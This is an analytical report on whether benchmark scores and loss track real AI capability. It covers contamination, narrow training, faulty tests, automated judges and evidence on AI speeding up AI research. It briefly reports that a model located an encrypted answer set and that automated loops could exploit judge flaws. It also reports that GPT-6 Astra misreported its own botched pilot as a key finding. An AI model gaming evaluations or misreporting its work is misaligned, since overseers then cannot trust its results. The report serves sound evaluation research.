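The timing of the changes makes the gap between loss and the index clearer. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was simply later to apply large-scale reinforcement learning to reasoning.

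According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. So the index sped up while loss was almost flat. When loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the index did not change pace again, and neither did a similar index that METR maintains.

Techkoll describes an explanation that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed on 5 December 2026. They think models differ both in the strength of the base model and in how well they use extra output tokens, the text a model produces while working on an answer. A model that uses this text better will score higher even if its base model's loss has hardly changed. OpenAI's models have relied on these two sources of progress in different proportions at different times, and both indices let models use output tokens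 flexibly. The steady rise of the indices could therefore hide a shift from one source to the other.

Loss cannot show how much a model benefits from working through a problem, because it measures how well the model predicts text that somebody has already written. Overfeed.news reports that, according to a post by OpenAI, reasoning step by step does not lower a model's perplexity. Similarly, a person could be bad at guessing the next line of a proof at sight but able to write the proof in an afternoon.

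METR published the explanation as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less than its full reports. Researchers could test it by giving old and new models the same questions with a small, fixed limit on output tokens. If the explanation is right, scores under that limit should have risen slowly from 2023 to 2025 and then sped up along with the fall in loss. If they did not speed up, that would make it more likely that the recent fall in loss reflects something about OpenAI's test text and has little to do with general ability.

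If the hypothesis is right, the scores of a company's finished models could rise for a year because it was using output tokens better, even if its pretraining loop produced nothing of value. To learn whether the pretraining loop works, the company has to keep the post-training recipe and the token allowance fixed and change only the base model.

### When the data changes

The most important objection to loss as a target concerns the text on which it is measured. Ord argues that OpenAI tests its models on code, while companies now emphasize code more in training. A model trained on more code would predict code better, but might be no better at anything else. Raschka expects some future gains to come from choices such as "how much code to put in the training mix".

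Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference. He measured loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, with three datasets in each group. The three losses correlated strongly across his 19 models, and the estimate of 52 percent hardly depended on which one he used. Individual datasets sometimes correlated less well.

That is reassuring about broad comparisons between models, but it does not fully answer Ord's objection. Across such a range of sizes, the larger models would predict both code and web text better even if each company had shifted its data heavily towards code. The models also come from outside OpenAI, whose record is in question. A better test would compare models of similar size trained on different amounts of code. Alternatively, OpenAI could publish losses on ordinary prose for the same 13 models.

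A loop that is allowed to choose its own training data can exploit the same weakness on a small scale. Suppose the current model has a loss of 0.90 on code and 2.50 on other text. The loop adds more code to the training mix, which lowers the loss on code to 0.85 and raises the loss on other text to 2.53. The new mix is then better by 0.05 on a test that is all code, but worse by 0.014 on a test that is one-fifth code. Both results are correct, so whether the change counts as a gain depends on how much code the developer put in the test. Neither fresh text nor repeated runs would expose a problem, because nobody has cheated or leaked anything.

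Cleaning the training data can make loss mislead in the opposite direction. If a filter removes advertisements and spam, the model will get worse at predicting them. A held-out sample of the raw web contains plenty of both, so loss on that sample may rise even as the model becomes more useful. An automated research loop that judges changes by this loss would then reject the filter.

These cases matter more because data appears to be the largest part of research. Patel and Han (2026) credit better data with a 12.0-fold gain in training efficiency and better model recipes with a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 5.5 doublings. Data contributed 3.6 of those, roughly two-thirds. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that loss is the most reliable guide when the data stays fixed, but most of the gain that Patel and Han measured came from changing the data.

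A company could keep its score sound by letting its loops change everything except the data. But by Patel and Han's figures, most of the past gains came from data, which the loops could no longer improve. AutoData's agents and some of the agents in Ning and colleagues' loop already search for better data.

A developer who wants those gains should measure loss on held-out text from several fields, including sources that neither the old data nor the new was chosen to resemble, and look at the loss on each source before averaging. If every loss falls, the new data is very likely better. If some fall and others rise, whether the average improves depends on how the test weights each source, so the developer should give the models trained on the old and new data the same post-training and compare what they can do.

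## Checking benchmark scores for leaked and narrow tests

A loop that improves post-training has to rely on benchmarks, because it leaves the base model's loss unchanged. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the best post-trained models that used similar amounts of pretraining compute. The base models came close on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but fell far short on hard mathematics and on following precise instructions. A post-training loop therefore has most to gain on those last two tasks.

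A benchmark score can rise more than capability does, even if nobody tampers with the scoring. If the benchmark is contaminated, the model has already seen the questions or answers and recalls what it should have worked out. If the test suite is narrow, the questions are new to the model, but it has trained so much on their format that its score has risen more than its skill. New questions of the same kind expose a leak but don't remove the advantage of training on the format, so a developer has to check for each problem separately.

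### How test questions reach a model

Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but a tenth of the questions have leaked into its training data. If it recalls all the leaked answers, it scores 100 percent on that tenth and 60 percent on the rest, or 64 percent overall. In general, a model whose accuracy would be $a$ without leaks scores $a + f(1-a)$ if it recalls the answers to a leaked fraction $f$ of the questions. Four points would be a respectable gain for a change to training, and a developer couldn't tell from the overall score whether the gain was real. A developer who knew which questions had leaked could compare the model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on the rest, but leaks take several forms, and each requires a separate search.

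| Route | How to look for it | What the search can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copied questions | Search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test | Any rewording |
| Paraphrases and near-duplicates | Find the training examples closest in meaning to each question, then have a language model or a person compare them | Problems that look different but have the same solution |
| Datasets derived from the benchmark | Trace where each dataset came from, and train with and without the doubtful ones | Sources that nobody recorded |
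| Answers found on the web during the test | Read the log of pages the model opened, block those sites and run the test again | Copies on sites nobody thought to block |

Searching for copied wording is quick enough to cover a whole training set, but it misses reworded copies. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions, and its scores on those tests rivalled GPT-4's. Searching by meaning instead, they found that two public pretraining datasets overlapped with 8 to 18 percent of HumanEval, the Python benchmark.

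Near-duplicates can also arise without anyone rewording a test, because people who write puzzles and programming problems reuse each other's ideas. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for them in the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. It found problems with the same meaning as 78 percent of a set from the programming contest site Codeforces, and exact copies of half the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark. Training on such duplicates raised scores, even on questions from the same benchmark that had no duplicate in the training data. A developer who holds back half of a benchmark as a check would therefore see a gain on that half too.

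These percentages give the share of test questions that closely resemble something in the training data, but they don't measure how much the overlap inflates the score. A person who had practiced on old contests would also do better on the next one, and few would call that cheating. But the score then measures how well the model handles problems much like those it was trained on, and a customer's problem may be less familiar.

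Derived datasets, like the one Claude Opus 4.6 used in PostTrainBench, are harder to spot because none of their examples has to resemble a test question.

Models that can search the web may find a test's answers while taking it, even if the answers never leaked into their training data. Researchers at Scale AI reported in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) that agents taking three well-known benchmarks found a copy of the test with its answers for about 3 percent of questions. When the researchers blocked the site that hosted the copies, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 percent, which changes the total score by less than half a point. Encrypting the answers does not always help. Prasad and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report of a model locating an encrypted answer set. Coding tests have a similar weakness. Some copies of the software projects in SWE-bench included the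 projects' later history, where an agent could look up the fix.

### Writing the test again

A developer who cannot inspect a model's training data can write new questions and see whether the model scores as well on them. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from language models. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to GSM8K on the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and how often people solve the problems correctly.

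Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The researchers also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the old problems. Models that were more likely to generate it tended to lose more accuracy on the new test. The relation was loose, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36, so memorised wording probably explains only part of the drop. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop, and even those that lost most could still solve many problems they had never seen.

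So the old scores were inflated but still informative. With either test, a developer would have correctly ranked a weak model below a much stronger one. The risk of a wrong ranking was greater for two models a few points apart, and a research loop mostly compares models like that.

A larger new test makes a real drop in score easier to detect. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If the new test has the same number and a model gets about 60 percent right, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so a drop of 8 points stands out. With only 100 new questions, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the developer could not tell the same drop from chance.

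Existing tests with different publication dates offer a less expensive check. Zhang and colleagues compared scores on MATH-500, which is older than every model in their sample, with scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest from February 2025. Models released before the contest could not have trained on its questions. They fitted

$$\text{logit}(y) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(m) + \gamma\,P$$

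where $y$ is a model's accuracy on AIME 2025, $m$ is its accuracy on MATH-500, and $P$ is 1 for models released after the contest and 0 for the rest. The logit of an accuracy $a$ is $\ln(a/(1-a))$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. If later models had seen the contest questions, they should score higher on AIME than their MATH-500 results predict, and $\gamma$ should be positive.

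The estimate was positive, but with 90 data points a shift at least that large would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of contamination but could not rule out a modest amount. Their method could also miss leaked tests or narrow training. If later models had seen more of both tests, or had been trained on more contest mathematics, both scores would rise and $\gamma$ could stay near zero.

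### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is harder to separate from ability when the test has mistakes. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems that engineers screened for OpenAI in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified No Longer Measures Frontier Coding Capabilities*.

OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and judged that at least 59.4 percent had serious faults. In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so they rejected working fixes. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

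OpenAI also used a model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. In one problem, from the web framework Django, the tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the description does not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced this setting in version 4.1.

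The two faults reinforce each other, because faulty tests reject sound fixes by models that work from the description, while a model that remembers the original fix knows which name to use. By OpenAI's count, about 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. If no model could pass those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 83.6 percent, yet Lermen counts several models above 85 percent by early 2026. Those models may have memorised fixes, but they may also have guessed some of the expected names, and some of the faulty tests may still be passable. Even so, a loop meant to raise its score from 84 to 86 percent would have been rewarding recall or lucky guesses at least as much as programming skill.

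Public software is especially prone to this problem. The code, its documentation and discussions of each bug are useful training text, so a developer who removed everything related to the benchmark would also remove much of what a programming model should learn.

### When practice raises the score more than the skill

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied what happens when developers train on material that resembles a test without using its questions. They do not regard this as malpractice. A company that knows customers will ask arithmetic questions has good reason to train on arithmetic. But if one company trains on more arithmetic than another, an arithmetic benchmark partly compares how much arithmetic each model was trained on.

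The researchers compared the scores of more than 50 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For the same pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 scored higher than earlier ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each test, and the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. If better pretraining had made the newer models more capable in general, they should have kept a lead after all the models had the same practice.

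In another experiment, the researchers used two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no clear advantage when they were scored by which answer text they assigned the highest probability. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, with lettered options, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. The questions still required the same knowledge, so the newer models were probably better at answering with a letter.

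A developer can use this method to check a post-training loop by giving the models from the old and new recipes the same additional training on the benchmark's kind of task, then comparing them. If the new model's lead disappears, the loop had mainly supplied task training that the old recipe lacked. That result would be plausible for the PostTrainBench agent whose small model beat Google's own version at function calling, if its score was legitimate.

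Whether such a gain is useful depends on the customer. A company that sells a model for writing function calls in exactly that format would be happy with a gain that came from practice. But it would be a mistake for a company to take the score as a sign of better reasoning, and a search for leaked questions would not reveal the mistake because none had leaked. The method also removes only the advantage from practice that its own material covers, so someone has to guess what kind of practice the loop has given the model.

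### Models that came after a leaderboard closed

Public leaderboards give developers a reason to train models for particular tests, so a leaderboard's closure is informative. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models with public weights on six benchmarks until 13 March 2025. Zhang and colleagues used it to estimate the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They estimated the score that 98 percent of models with that much compute would not exceed, so that a few outliers would not determine the result.

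They then tested 2,400 models that had never been on the leaderboard, released between April 2024 and March 2026, some of them after it had closed. On most of the tests, the new models stayed under the boundary that the old ones had set. The main exceptions were on MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, where models with the most compute exceeded it.

The reported comparison does not show whether competition for a place on the leaderboard was the only thing keeping scores high. If it was, later models should have fallen well below the old boundary, but the comparison shows only that the best of them did not exceed it, not how far below it they were. The questions also remained public after the leaderboard closed, so developers could still train on them. The result does suggest that a year of changes to post-training did little to raise the best scores for a given amount of compute,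 except in mathematics. If the old boundary was inflated, though, it could hide some real improvement.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that, over the whole period of the data, the highest attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 percent on MATH Lvl 5, but only from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. A rising score on one mathematics benchmark could mean either that small models have become far better at mathematics or that they have become better at that style of problem in particular.

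### What a combined index can correct

One way to protect against a bad test is to use many. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

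where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer program finds the values that best fit all the known scores together, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests, provided that other models link those tests. The choice of units is arbitrary. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150.

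Suppose a model scores 50 percent on each of ten equally difficult and equally sharp benchmarks, and a leak then raises one score to 90 percent. That score alone would imply that the model's capability rose by $\ln 9/\alpha$, or about $2.2/\alpha$. The best fit to all ten scores is 54 percent on each, which implies a rise of only $0.16/\alpha$, about a fourteenth as much. The leak is also visible in the scores, because one lies 36 points above the fitted value while the other nine lie 4 points below it.

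Suppose instead that nothing has leaked, but practice on short questions with checkable answers lifts all ten scores from 50 to 54 percent. The index rises by the same amount as before, but this time every score matches the fit perfectly, so a developer checking for outliers would find none. Adding ten more benchmarks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

The second case is more worrying for the real index. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and 14 points a year among the reasoning models that followed. In its earlier work on this acceleration, Epoch AI warned that the measures that sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had deliberately targeted and where programs can check the answers. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check. The faster rise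 is therefore good evidence that models improved at programming and mathematics, but weaker evidence that they improved equally at everything else.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), illustrates how large the difference might be. It compares task lengths predicted from the index with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the predictions are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of each ratio may come from converting the index into hours and extrapolating a trend, so the ratios don't directly measure how far practice has inflated the benchmarks.

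Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike a thermometer, no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size. A benchmark score reflects something related to capability, but a small change in one may correspond to a large change in the other. By this argument, a company can use the index to rank its models but should not conclude that a loop that added 4 points this year improved capability twice as much as one that added 2 points last year.

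The index is also rather coarse for judging a loop. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, that interval spans more than five months of progress. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored within two points of Fable 5. A developer can detect smaller differences by comparing two versions of one model on identical tests, but most of the changes a loop finds would still be too small to see.

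### Harder tests and how soon models catch up

Benchmarks stop being useful when models get nearly everything right. This has affected the evaluator METR, which measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had nearly saturated the tests. METR had few very long tasks, and it had estimated the human time for many of those instead of measuring it. If horizons double every four months, the ends of that interval are more than 14 months of progress apart.

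With so few difficult tasks left, the choice of statistical method also began to matter. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model that March, which lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less. A company that used the horizon to judge its research could have mistaken the original error for a gain or the correction for a setback.

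Another set of tasks, which measures what models can do without writing out any reasoning, became too easy even sooner than its makers had expected. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that the time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra, released later in 2026, probably had a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scored so close to the top of the test.

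METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers to score. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

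METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, still reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the bar must have been lower than real usefulness. The improvement suggests progress on work that can't be graded automatically, which is evidence against the idea that all recent progress comes from practice on checkable tasks. But a trend based on a few human grades is much less precise than a trend in test scores. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

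The usual answer to leaked and exhausted benchmarks is to write new ones and keep them private. OpenAI recommended this when it dropped SWE-bench Verified, but admitted that tests that experts write and mark take a lot of resources. GSM1k shows that new questions can work well against leaks. It helps less against narrowness, because its writers copied the old test's style as closely as they could. A model that had drilled on thousands of similar arithmetic problems would have done equally well on both tests. To detect this drilling, the writers would also have had to change the format, for example by hiding the same arithmetic in a long invoice with a mistake in it. Any drop in score would then be harder to interpret, since the new task might simply be more difficult.

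Private tests take much more work to build when the tasks are long. If an evaluator wants 50 tasks of 40 hours each, and has three skilled people attempt each one to measure how long it takes, the attempts alone take 6,000 hours. That is about three years of full-time work for one person, not counting the time to write the tasks or check the answers. How long the test stays useful depends on how fast models improve. A test that can separate models across 20 points of the Epoch index will be useful for about 40 months if the best models gain 6 points a year, but for only about 17 months if they gain 14.

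A loop can also make a private test's scores unreliable without ever seeing a question. Prasad and colleagues point to earlier work showing that repeated scoring against the same hidden answers leaks enough information about them for an attack to climb a public leaderboard. Even without an attack, the highest score among many models tends to be inflated by luck, an effect called the winner's curse. If 100 models all had a true accuracy of 50 percent and made independent mistakes, the top scorer on a private test of 1,000 questions would score about 4 points too high.

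A developer should therefore let the loop search on public or disposable tests, and use the private test only for the few changes the developer is about to adopt. The loop should see only a pass or fail result from the private test, and the developer should save some unused questions for a later year. Models that run on another company's servers need a separate set of questions, because that company receives a copy of whatever is sent to them. For open-ended tasks, judges' time is the scarce resource, since a person has to read each new answer even if the question has stayed secret.

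## Checking that higher scores carry over to real work

Customers sometimes refuse repaired software, floor plans or research reports that a grading program would pass. After checking for leaked and narrow tests, a developer still has to find out how often people would accept the new model's work. Several groups have measured this by having people judge AI work as they would a colleague's or a contractor's.

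### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from twelve open-source projects. The people responsible for each project's code, called maintainers, review proposed changes, or patches, and decide whether to add them. To see how far maintainers' judgement differs from the benchmark's automatic tests, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. The oldest model dated from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

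The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so some of their rejections reflect taste or mood. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50 percent.

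Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The adjustment is uncertain because it uses a rate based on 47 patches, which has a standard error of about 7 points. It favours the models, since the gap was 35 points without it.

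Many of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests even though they broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the reported problem. OpenAI had criticized the benchmark's tests mainly for rejecting working fixes, but these patches show that the tests also accept faulty ones. METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch came to being acceptable. Their judgments still roughly halved the scores when every patch rated more than 80 percent of the way there was counted as acceptable, so near misses do not explain the gap.

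A loop that chose models by their test results would have ranked Claude Opus 4 as a bigger advance than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 produced 60 patches that passed the tests, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the number the maintainers would accept barely rose because the extra patches were mostly badly written. Sonnet 4.5 produced only three more passing patches than Opus 4, but its code was better, so the maintainers had more reason to welcome it.

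METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after the maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they usually run, but they also waived their usual requirement that a patch include its own tests.

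If developers were training their models to pass the benchmark at the expense of useful code, the gap between benchmark scores and acceptance should have widened over time. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the benchmark when they came out, the difference was 4 points with a standard error of 12. The study is therefore strong evidence that the scores overstated usefulness, but only weak evidence that the overstatement was growing.

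### Freelance projects and a reasonable client

Maintainers judged patches of a few lines, whereas *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on whole projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. The researchers, mainly at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelancing site. They left out work that needs a physical presence, conversation with the client or a long wait for results. They paid experienced freelancers for samples of past work and added some projects from other sources. After checking and cleaning, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis.

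Each project includes a written brief, the files needed to do the job, and a professional's finished work. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. One client wants an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, about a minute long and set to a recorded voice-over. Another wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone.

Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. A checklist would also have been easier for an automated research loop to exploit.

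In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, so Manus had succeeded mostly on cheaper jobs. Across all the agents, evaluators judged 46 percent of the submissions to be poor quality and 36 percent to be incomplete. Some agents delivered files that would not open, or videos that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

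Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three newer models. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates these results to July and gives a slightly higher figure for Claude Fable 5, 16.1 percent. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score for Fable 5.2 at high effort, along with two other scores for comparison.

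| Agent or model | Results published | Projects completed to a client's standard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3 |

With 240 projects, a score of 41 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so the rise cannot be due to luck. Some of it came from a better setup. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a separate critic agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two models had $50, because Fable 5 costs more per token. Customers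 can buy the same setup, so it belongs in a measure of usefulness, but a developer who wants to attribute a higher score to a change in training has to hold the setup constant.

Leaks are an unlikely explanation, because the researchers keep 230 of the projects private and nobody can find the briefs by searching the web. Benchmark scores also rose steeply over these 13 months. If most of that rise had come from memorised answers and practice on test formats, the best agent probably would not have gone from 6 acceptable projects to about 99.

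### When a program does the judging

Human evaluators averaged 11.4 minutes per judgement, which is too slow for a loop that tries hundreds of ideas. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness until it accepted about 3 percent of the work from four earlier models, as human evaluators had.

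The judge accepted far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.3 percent, and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.3 percent. Nobody had trained either model to score well with this judge. An automated research loop that used the judge's verdicts as a score would have selected for whatever flaws the judge overlooked, and would probably have widened the error.

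One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows what such a judge can overlook. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 handed in an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the model in the right program and inspect it to discover this, and current agents are still poor at operating such programs. A client in a hurry might have missed it too. So work for a paying customer can be gamed like a test, at least until the customer tries to use it.

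The automated judge still put the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A developer could use it to discard weak candidates but would need people to assess how good the rest are.

Human judgements need checking as well. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but judges often agree by chance when nearly all the work is bad. Two judges who each accepted a random 3 percent of submissions would agree on $0.97^2 + 0.03^2$, or 94 percent, of them. Another task provides better evidence. Evaluators compared two agents' work, with ties allowed, and agreed 57 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. They rarely picked opposite winners. Agreement on acceptance will become better evidence as agents improve, because chance agreement falls when judges accept more of the work. Two judges who each accepted 40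 percent at random would agree on only 52 percent.

### Equal index scores and unequal usefulness

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

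Hong and colleagues call that a failure, because they would have rejected every piece or sent it back. The missing 35 percent can also be the part that matters most. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A research manager who read only the conclusion would have been misled, even if most of the work behind it was sound.

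*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in the November round, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index would have given a company no reason to choose one over the other.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI selects the tasks. It had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and its staff now leave part of that work to AI. A test that drops each task once a model can do it will continue to show no passes. Two Claude models also met the lower standard Epoch AI expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

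An index can hide such differences because it averages scores for different skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the scores of two earlier versions by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall to Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Astra's strength was mathematics, where it scored a record 170. A customer who needs a model only for software would do better to ignore the overall figure.

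Model rankings also vary across kinds of real work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but judged it bad at software engineering. Users may also see no difference between models on their own tasks. Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5, but in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects most people to notice little improvement in everyday use and a clear one on long or difficult tasks. A developer therefore has to test a change on the kind of work its own customers use the model for.

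### A doubling on well-specified tasks

Anthropic's recent progress is the most important case of people inferring better research from better scores. METR staff worked at the company from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

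The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can examine the trend in scores much better than the explanation for it.

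Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) dropped the qualifier "well-specified tasks" and summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But an index of benchmarks leaves out most of the problems the maintainers and Epoch AI's staff complained about, such as untidy code and misread experiments.

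How much AI would have to help researchers to cause such a doubling is a separate question. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out from two assumptions. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency with which a company uses it. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding more efficient methods takes both labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $K$, and if both matter equally, the rate of discovery is

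$$R \propto \sqrt{L K}$$

Tripling $R$ with $K$ unchanged requires nine times the labour, so the range is roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises the present figure to about ten, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

That match is less reassuring than it looks. If practice on test-like tasks has inflated the index, Cotra's starting figure is too high and so is everything calculated from it. People can also misjudge how much AI helps. In early 2025 METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, which surprised METR and other experts.

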